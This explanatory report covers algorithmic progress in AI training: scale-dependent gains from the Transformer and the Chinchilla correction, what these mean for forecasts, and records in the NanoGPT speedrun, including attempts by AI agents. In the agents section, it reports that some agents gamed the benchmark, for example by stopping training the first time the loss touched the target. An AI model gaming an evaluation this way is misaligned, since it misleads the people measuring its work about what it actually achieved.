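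The researchers took other gains from the literature: about 2-fold from mixtures of experts, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a factor of about 76. The statistical estimate is about 290 times that.

### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern Transformer, the older-style Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what came before, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. For each design, they fitted the formula

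loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

On logarithmic axes, each formula is a straight line with slope α. The lines for the two Transformers are nearly parallel, so six years of refinements gave an advantage that barely changes with scale. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. In the sketch below, T marks the modern Transformer and L the LSTM.

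```
high loss |*
          |    T L
          |        T  L
          |            T    L
          |                T     L
          |                    T       L
          |                        T        L
low loss  |                            T          L
          +--------------------------------------------
           10¹³    10¹⁵    10¹⁷    10¹⁹    10²¹    10²³
                  training compute (operations)
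```

Each row is one level of loss, so the distance from T to L is the compute-equivalent gain. The lines meet near 10¹³ operations and then move apart. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain as a function of the Transformer's compute:

gain ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388

The exponent 0.388 is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, which would be zero if the two slopes were equal.

| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
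|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220× |

Every hundredfold increase in compute makes the gain about six times as large. Improvements like this are scale-dependent, so a test at one scale can't establish how large the gain will be at another.

### What makes up the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute budget of 2023. That figure follows the trend for notable models. Extending the lines to the compute used in the largest runs would give bigger gains.

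| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are again logarithmic, so the first row's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360 = 2.55 ÷ 3.53, or 72%. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026 still gives the total from the paper's first version, 6,930.

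The second row is called the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at similar rates, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, the OpenAI rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the DeepMind rule gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens.

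DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for the first model and 2.12 for the second. Following the DeepMind rule would reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also depends on scale, rising from about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations to about 7-fold at 10²³ by the same formula. Much of this progress consists of undoing a recommendation from two years earlier.

The total gain of 3,360-fold works out to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The statistical estimate is 6.5 times larger, and the difference could come from better data, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in the fitted slopes. But at 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with small budgets may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

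### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Every model in the series has the same 2-fold advantage over a dense Transformer (one without separate experts), so progress measured against that baseline is 0% a year. Measured against an LSTM, the advantage grows 63% a year.

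With the fitted slopes, growth of 63% a year corresponds to training compute growing about 3.5-fold a year:

| Year | Training compute (first year = 1) | Gain over an LSTM (first year = 1) | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2× |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2× |
| 2 | 12 | 2.7 | 2× |
| 3 | 43 | 4.3 | 2× |
| 4 | 150 | 7.1 | 2× |

Both measurements are correct. An LSTM would need a much larger multiple of the Transformer's compute in year 4 than in year 0. But nobody has invented anything in the meantime, and a developer who already uses Transformers has gained only the benefit of the extra compute.

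A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from one old idea and a steadily growing supply of chips. The Transformer was introduced in 2017, but on this account its benefits arrived gradually over the following years, as training runs became large enough to benefit from it. That would explain why measured efficiency rises fairly steadily even though model designs have changed little since 2017.

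### Weak points of the experiments

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the headline total depends on extrapolating a line by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficient A fixed, which also shifts the line away from the losses they had measured, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

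Even the narrower range extends above 22,000, so the experiments can't establish how much of the statistical estimate remains unexplained. The ranking is more reliable, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain in all these variations.

The formulas fit the measured points very closely, but that is only weak evidence that the lines stay straight beyond them. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who finds the argument persuasive overall, calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the scale-dependence might change with scale. The experiments seem to have been so small mainly because of a limited budget. The final set took three days on eight V100 chips.

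The comparison also depends on the choice of LSTM. This one had a single layer, but a two-layer version did worse at every size and had a flatter slope. Tuning is a more serious concern, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might steepen the LSTM's line. The training method also let the LSTM learn only from connections up to 32 tokens apart.

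Other choices could have favoured the LSTM. All the models trained on texts of only 128 tokens, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they exploit long texts. The gap might therefore be larger with longer texts. The result also concerns a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) presents a modern recurrent design as competitive with Transformers, so the flat slope may not apply to recurrent models in general.

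Mixtures of experts probably provide more than the assumed 2-fold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 commentary from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the researchers' summary of their paper on the LessWrong forum, cites further tests in which the gain was 3-fold when one in eight experts was active and 6-fold when one in 32 was.

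If the benefit of mixtures of experts also depends on scale, the 0% in the reference example is too low, because their advantage over a dense Transformer would slowly grow too. The general point would still hold, since that growth would also come from extra compute, but three changes would matter instead of two.

The 3,360-fold total does not include better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure its effect. The experiment combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

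The paper concludes that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding the separate effects of data and recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7). This looks like the same shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined architectural changes, although noise in the tests could explain part of it.

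The small gain from recipes supports the view that architecture has improved slowly since the Transformer, because every recipe in the comparison is a Transformer. The large gain from data is harder to extend to frontier models. Small models benefit from carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost any text and may lose more from having less of it. The experiment also left out synthetic text and new material from human experts, which could raise the contribution of data again.

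Gundlach and colleagues didn't test post-training, and their list of innovations ends in 2023. They cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth about ten times more training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale as well, because a model must already succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but no one has measured this cleanly. Some newer designs also give larger gains at larger scales. Chen and colleagues found that making a model deeper during training gave a 1.55-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations, and that the gain grew from there. They add that improvements whose gain stays the same at every scale are still more common.

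### Advances that depend on compute and advances that don't

In a smaller study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any size. From published results, they estimated that adopting the Transformer was equivalent to using 20 to 50 times more compute. Its smaller 2017 version beat an English-to-German translation system that had used 23 times as much compute, and the larger version roughly matched an English-to-French system that had used 52 times as much. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they class as compute-independent, were each equivalent to about 1.7 times as much compute.

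They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one innovation at a time to a basic Transformer. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Classified as | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (tokens use only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
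| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The results only partly support Sanderson and colleagues' categories, though the researchers see them as confirmation. The two compute-dependent methods improved with model size, but neither broke even, so the experiment doesn't show that they help in large models. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and their combined gain nearly halved. If the gains kept shrinking, these methods would matter little at the frontier. But two sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run for the larger model.

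In the test, FlashAttention left the number of training steps needed almost unchanged but cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. Under a strict definition, its compute-equivalent gain is 1, so Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their total.

Leaving FlashAttention out is consistent, but it hides a possible connection to the gains from scale-dependent algorithms. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, much research on models mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, with FlashAttention as one example. If that's right, kernels and methods that stabilise training helped make possible the large runs in which scale-dependent algorithms produce their gains. None of the experiments here measures that contribution, because the older methods work well enough at these sizes.

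### Consequences for forecasts

Many forecasts extend a past yearly rate, such as 3-fold, into the future. If much of that rate came from growing compute, extending it means implicitly assuming that compute will keep growing. With the fitted slopes, a 5-fold yearly increase in compute raises the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM 1.9-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow 1.3-fold a year, and if compute stayed constant, the advantage would not grow.

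Forethought estimates the size of this effect using the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured along the actual growth in compute, but only every 13 months when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Using the paper's latest version would change both figures. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute comes from the Transformer, so progress at that scale was even slower for a developer who already had Transformers.

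A forecaster could also count the same gain twice by multiplying the growth in compute by a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs, then using the Transformer's curve to predict performance. That curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so it already includes the gain from switching to the Transformer. The forecaster should either express everything in LSTM-equivalent compute and use the LSTM's curve, or use the Transformer's curve and count only improvements made since the Transformer.

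Some forecasts are less vulnerable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models whether developers with small budgets can keep up with the leaders, treats algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier on compute. Adding scale-dependent progress would not change its conclusions as long as compute keeps growing, because a steeper curve has the same effect as faster growth in compute. With the slopes above, a tenfold increase in compute for a Transformer is equivalent to about a 24-fold increase for an LSTM.

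Forethought discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal also called for restricting research, on the expectation that the compute needed for a given capability would fall 3-fold a year. If progress at a fixed scale is slower than that, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But a plan to keep increasing compute while holding algorithms back would be harder to carry out, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer is so much better than an LSTM that someone would notice.

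The most disputed forecasts concern AI research speeding itself up. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI systems, and so on, without more chips. Epoch AI's Ho points out that in existing models of this process, past progress is explained by research effort, sometimes together with the compute used for experiments. These models leave out gains from larger training runs, so their estimates of what research alone can achieve are probably too high. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

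Finding scale-dependent algorithms may also take a lot of compute, because they can look useless in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes this argument. Josephson also worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues. The researcher Tom Davidson objects, as Josephson reports, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, which may be enough to reveal the effect.

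Another objection is that past research may be a poor guide to what researchers would find if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the field found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute made them worth finding. Under a fixed compute budget, human or AI researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. This is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how much they would find.

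Some readers draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. If two changes account for most of the progress, a third could bring another large gain, and one commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* asks what would happen after it. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may make useful some algorithms that were useless before, so an explosion that began at 10³² operations could find far more than one that began at 10²⁷. Two examples in eleven years provide almost no basis for estimating when the next such change will come.

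Limited compute may also slow progress on data less than progress on architectures. AI systems could improve training data by trying many ways of selecting text and testing the results on small models, an idea Dwarkesh Podcast credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. How much this could speed up progress depends on whether the selection methods that help small models also help large ones, and the podcast's experiment was too small to tell.

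## Public competitions to train a model faster on fixed hardware

Public speed competitions are experiments with far more participants than one research group has. Everyone trains on the same chips, and the shortest time to a fixed loss on the same test wins. A new record must therefore come from fewer operations or higher utilisation rather than better chips or a larger budget. The organisers also publish the full code of every record, whereas leading AI companies mostly keep theirs secret.

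### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best-known of these competitions. Entrants train a language model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the loss on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. That loss corresponds to choosing the next token from about 27 equally likely ones. The target comes from a 2024 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which reproduced GPT-2 and reached that loss in 45 minutes.

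Chips of the same type don't all run at exactly the same speed, so entrants rerun the previous record on their own machine before testing their changes. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new. The organisers subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record, setting a new record of 85.58 seconds.

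From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, an analyst used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help sort these records by how obvious each idea was.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters |
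| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of an old one | Bigram hash embedding, which gives the model extra numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Shallow | A new setting or a ready-made library | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. Since the gains multiply, deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of 1.5, or about 11% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Sorting changes into these categories takes judgement, and a shallow change can rest on deep work done elsewhere. For example, one record-setting run cut training time by about 30% just by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention kernels.

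The analyst also sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the competition | 1.6× | 14% |

The training time fell from 45 minutes to about 3 in the first eight months. It then fell to 1.43 minutes over the next fourteen months, a speedup of about 1.9-fold a year. Among the first 20 records, only Muon, which later helped train large models such as Kimi K2, was a new invention, compared with about a third of the later records. The early pace therefore mostly reflects how far the starting program lagged behind known methods.

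Progress was uneven even in the slower phase. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an October 2025 post, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. A competition's pace depends partly on how many people are working on it.

### The record since March 2026

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the gain from every record since January 2025. More than 70 records in a row each cut the training time by at most 8.1%, and together they brought it from 214 seconds to 67.6. A single entry combining several changes then cut it by 40.9%, to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, which would bring the total speedup since 2024 to about 400-fold.

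FlashAttention-3 contributed very little to the speedups in this list. The record that introduced it also included two other changes, and together the three cut training time by 2.9%. That is about what one would expect, since the texts were short and the code already had an efficient attention kernel.

Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors (CPUs), which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text showing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. When the model predicts a token, it receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns during training how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduced the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

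This does save time on the same machine, but it's a different kind of result from the earlier ones, most of which made a neural network learn faster. Brunborg's loss comes from a network combined with a lookup table that contains information from far more text than the network trains on. Such a system can match GPT-2 at predicting web pages without necessarily matching it at anything else.

On a logarithmic scale, Brunborg's record accounts for about half of the gain since January 2025, and the 40.9% entry for another 15%. Before those two, the competition looked like a good example of steady progress through many small improvements. A trend fitted to the first 70 or so records would have missed about two thirds of the gain since January 2025.

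### Operations and utilisation since 2024

A shorter training time doesn't show whether the program needs fewer operations or does them faster. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI models to estimate how many operations each record run used and compared those estimates with the running times. Nearly all of the roughly 30-fold speedup came from fewer operations. Everything else, including better kernels and shorter number formats, contributed a factor of about 1.1.

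That seems low, given that 18 records in Brunborg's list between January 2025 and the spring of 2026 mention only kernels, communication between chips, number formats or software versions. Multiplying their gains gives a factor of about 1.2, or a fifth of the progress in that period on a logarithmic scale. The estimates of operations may be too rough to resolve the difference. It's also possible that other changes reduced utilisation, for example by replacing large matrix multiplications with many small steps, and that the new kernels mostly made up for it.

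In either case, a small factor is to be expected, because Karpathy's 2024 program already had FlashAttention, fused kernels and other optimisations, and utilisation has a ceiling. The competition began after most of these gains had been made, so it can't show how large they were.

Entrants in a second speedrun, *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), train a small model for spreadsheet-like data on one L40S chip. The starting code was less polished, and it used 32-bit numbers throughout and processed one dataset at a time. The records cut training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. The number of datasets needed fell 22-fold, from 80,576 to 3,648, and the time per dataset fell by the remaining factor of 3.7. Fewer operations may explain some of that 3.7, but better utilisation and number formats could still have contributed much more than in the NanoGPT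 speedrun, where the corresponding factor was 1.1.

### What happened between 2019 and 2024

To estimate the gains that came before the speedrun, Gundlach compared two training runs of the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy matched the result for $672 in 2024. Over those five years, peak operations per dollar rose about 10-fold by Gundlach's calculation, and Karpathy used about 3 times fewer operations. Dividing the 2019 cost by both factors should give the 2024 cost, unless something else also improved:

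$50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3 = $1,667

Karpathy paid $672, so a factor of 2.5 remains. This remaining factor would be 2.1 with a starting cost of $43,000, and Gundlach gives roughly 2.25. It includes higher utilisation and anything else the other two factors miss.

The result depends heavily on how many times the original run went through its training text, which OpenAI never disclosed. Gundlach assumes about 10 passes, but other estimates range from 12 to 100. With 20 passes, the saving in operations doubles and the remainder almost disappears.

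The hardware factor is also questionable, and correcting it moves the result in the opposite direction. Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, twice the 989 trillion for ordinary 16-bit matrix multiplication. Nvidia's higher 16-bit figure applies only when half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros that the chip can skip. With the 989 trillion figure, operations per dollar rose only about 5.5-fold, and the remainder grows to nearly 4.

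| Cost in 2019 | Gain in operations per dollar | Saving in operations | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10× | 3× | 2.5× |
| $43,000 | 10× | 3× | 2.1× |
| $43,000 | 10× | 6× (20 passes) | 1.1× |
| $43,000 | 5.5× (ordinary 16-bit peak) | 3× | 3.9× |

The last row can also be expressed as utilisation, the share of the hardware's peak operations that a run used. With 10 passes, or 100 billion tokens, the original run took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Its 32 TPU devices could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ in a week at their peak of 420 trillion per second each, so utilisation was about 11%. Karpathy's run needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At $3.44 per chip-hour, its $672 pays for 195 hours on an H100, enough for 7 × 10²⁰ operations at peak, so utilisation was 43%.

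A rise from 11% to 43% is plausible, since 43% is within the usual range for well-run training. But Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could be off by a factor of four, so the gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 9-fold. Utilisation for a model of this size probably rose several-fold at most, and did so before the speedrun began.

### Why the totals since 2019 disagree

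Parker Whitfill estimates that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware became 707 times as fast between 2019 and 2026. In Gundlach's comparison, the cost fell by a factor of 75. Yet both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year.

The totals cover different periods and count different gains. Gundlach's total of 75 is $50,000 divided by $672. It stops in 2024, before the speedrun's gains, and includes a factor of about 10 from cheaper chips. Whitfill's total of 707 continues to 2026 and excludes cheaper chips, but it includes speed gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention.

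A yearly gain of 1.6- to 1.7-fold compounds to between 27- and 41-fold over seven years. For Whitfill's total to reach 707-fold, other improvements must have contributed a further 17- to 26-fold, far more than the roughly 2-fold gain that Gundlach finds.

Much of this gap probably comes from how number formats are treated. A modern chip is built for 16-bit matrix multiplication and runs older 32-bit code far below its peak, so moving to 16 bits counts as a large software gain in a comparison on fixed hardware. Gundlach's hardware factor uses the 16-bit peak for both the 2019 and 2024 chips, so the remainder excludes this gain. The same problem arose with the four versions of FlashAttention.

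Better use of data may also explain some of the gap. The speedrun holds the training data fixed, but Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion tokens, where the original run used perhaps 100 billion. Gundlach calculates that including this reduction would raise the 30-fold gain to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Multiplying 300 by the 2.25 from the earlier calculation gives 675, close to Whitfill's 707. The agreement may well be accidental, since the two totals seem to combine different factors.

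Most of the 10-fold data saving comes from avoiding two inefficiencies in OpenAI's training. OpenAI trained on a fairly small collection of text many times, which wastes computation, and it didn't yet know how much data suited a model of each size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone was worth 2- to 4-fold, and now doubts that most progress comes from improvements in data, at least for general language prediction.

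As a cross-check, the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source program for training language models, ranks versions by how long they take on eight H100s to beat the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. In January 2026, Karpathy reported a time of 3.04 hours and a cost of about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell about 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

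Part of this 600-fold reduction comes from cheaper computing. Karpathy paid about $3 per chip-hour, so a dollar bought 6.3 times as many operations as in 2019, based on the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak. Dividing 600 by 6.3 leaves a gain of roughly 95-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, from methods, data and utilisation together. With Gundlach's higher figure for the H100, that gain would be about 47-fold.

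Byrnes also uses nanochat as a sanity check in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and guesses that improved learning algorithms other than the Transformer have contributed perhaps a 10-fold gain since 2018. The numbers above are compatible with that guess. If utilisation rose about 4-fold and better text contributed 2- to 4-fold, the 95-fold gain leaves roughly 6- to 12-fold for everything else.

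The gains came unevenly. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 9-fold in a year and a half, from $672 in 2024 to $73 in January 2026, and cheaper chips explain very little of that drop. Many of the improvements came from the speedrun. The $672 and $73 runs had different targets, and Karpathy's 2024 program wasn't meant to be as fast as possible, so the drop is partly another case of catching up.

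### The yearly rate

Gundlach's 1.61-fold yearly gain also depends on the choice of dates. The speedrun achieved its 30-fold saving in about two years, a rate of more than 5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads the saving over the seven years since 2019 because the starting program still had roughly GPT-2's design. This is reasonable, since many of the early records used ideas that researchers had published in the intervening years. But it means that the competition measures only how much progress had accumulated by the end, not when it happened.

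The result is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach derives from the controlled experiments for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach calls the match suspicious, and the details support that view. The experiments cover 2012 to 2023, and much of the gain they measured came from the Transformer, which the speedrun's starting model already used. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that suit only this competition, and some from innovations that the experiments missed.

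### The cost of further progress

One would expect each further gain to take more work as easy ideas run out. In interviews, two prolific contributors described six of their records, which took about 142 hours of work and cut training time by a combined 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model's estimates for all the records, adjusted upward because they were lower than the contributors' own, gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is around $2,500 of labour per 1%.

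Contributors spend most of that time on ideas that fail. One contributor spent 25 hours on a record that saved 0.7%, and about 20 of those hours produced nothing usable. Computing was comparatively cheap, at $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

The cost of a 1% gain hardly changed as the record fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. At that rate, halving the time costs about $170,000 in labour. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind the papers that contributors drew on, as well as about 500 more hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas in general.

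The records from later in 2026 also show how little such a rate can predict. At $2,500 per 1%, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have cost about $440,000, but the reduction came from one new idea.

### AI agents in the competition

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 speedrun records, starting each time from the previous record's code. The models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. But within months, AI systems were contributing to new records. According to *Aster* (2026), a system called Locus achieved a 0.9% speedup, Hiverge achieved 1.3%, and Aster achieved 1.6%, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. In Brunborg's list, the entry that appears to be Aster's saved only 0.5%, perhaps because other people had improved some of the same kernels before Aster's change entered the official record.

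Researchers tested agents more systematically in July 2026. They started six models from the 85.56-second record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each to cover running the model and its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when the researchers repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 was better value than people for the first $3,300 of spending and GPT-5.5 for the first $2,300, but beyond those amounts people would have achieved more for the same money.

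The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but found them mostly unoriginal. One of the better ones was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text. Others exploited the test, for instance by stopping training the first time the loss touched the target.

Agents can also recall past records instead of discovering improvements. In trial runs that started from a much older record, Claude Opus 4.7 referred to later improvements as "known". The main runs avoided this by starting from a recent record, and none of the models showed any knowledge of later improvements.

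The AI company Recursive had done somewhat better a month earlier with its own automated system, which it described in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026). According to BestHub's summary, *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system reduced the speedrun record by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

Another track of the competition counts training steps instead of seconds and mainly allows changes to how the program adjusts the parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran two agents on this track for two weeks in the spring, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents had access to other people's submissions, so it is hard to tell how much they discovered themselves.

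Prime Intellect's August follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600 steps.

| Model | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
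| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in the July test, closed a tenth as much of the gap as Fable 5. The models mostly tried similar ideas, and the stronger ones led because they tested them better. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under older settings, and removed changes that no longer helped. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Each model's result is its best of several runs, and chance plays a large part, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

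### What a small model and a fixed target leave out

The speedrun's gains seem to carry over to somewhat larger models. Gundlach finds similar improvements at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger in the small model. But 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the innovations probably won't scale. Some settings may work only at one model size.

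An idea that helps only large models also can't set a record in this competition. The competition's small, regular gains are therefore weak evidence against the view that a few scale-dependent changes account for most progress in large models.

Entrants can also tailor their programs to the test. One record-setting program stopped the model from assigning probability to impossible continuations while its loss was measured, which saved 0.4%. When the total time is only a few seconds, starting the program and loading data also take up a larger share of it. Gundlach therefore suggests tracking operations and the amount of training data in future, because savings in these are more likely to carry over to other models than savings in seconds.

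AlgoPerf, a competition from the industry group MLCommons, avoids some of this by testing each training algorithm on several unrelated tasks, such as image recognition and translation. The models and hardware are fixed, and entrants can change only how the parameters are adjusted. In the first round, with results in 2024, the winning entry trained models about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard method. That gain is larger than the gain from almost any single speedrun record but far smaller than the speedrun's total, which suggests that improvements that work across many tasks are harder to find than those that suit a single model.

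## Which ideas since 2022 count as major

A list of recent ideas should contain many of modest value if progress is steady, and a few that stand out if it comes in jumps. Which ideas stand out depends on how "major" is defined, and there are at least five reasonable definitions.

### Five tests that disagree

The most obvious test of whether an idea is major is the size of its compute-equivalent gain, but a large gain needn't come from an idea that anyone can name. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher gets the same score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its published method obviously explains why. Byrnes suspects that the training data explains the difference, since DeepMind trained Gopher on a collection with about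 20 times as much text from books.

Another test is whether the gain grows with training compute, as it did for the two changes that account for most of the measured progress before 2023. This is hard to judge early. Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Ho thinks, for example, that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

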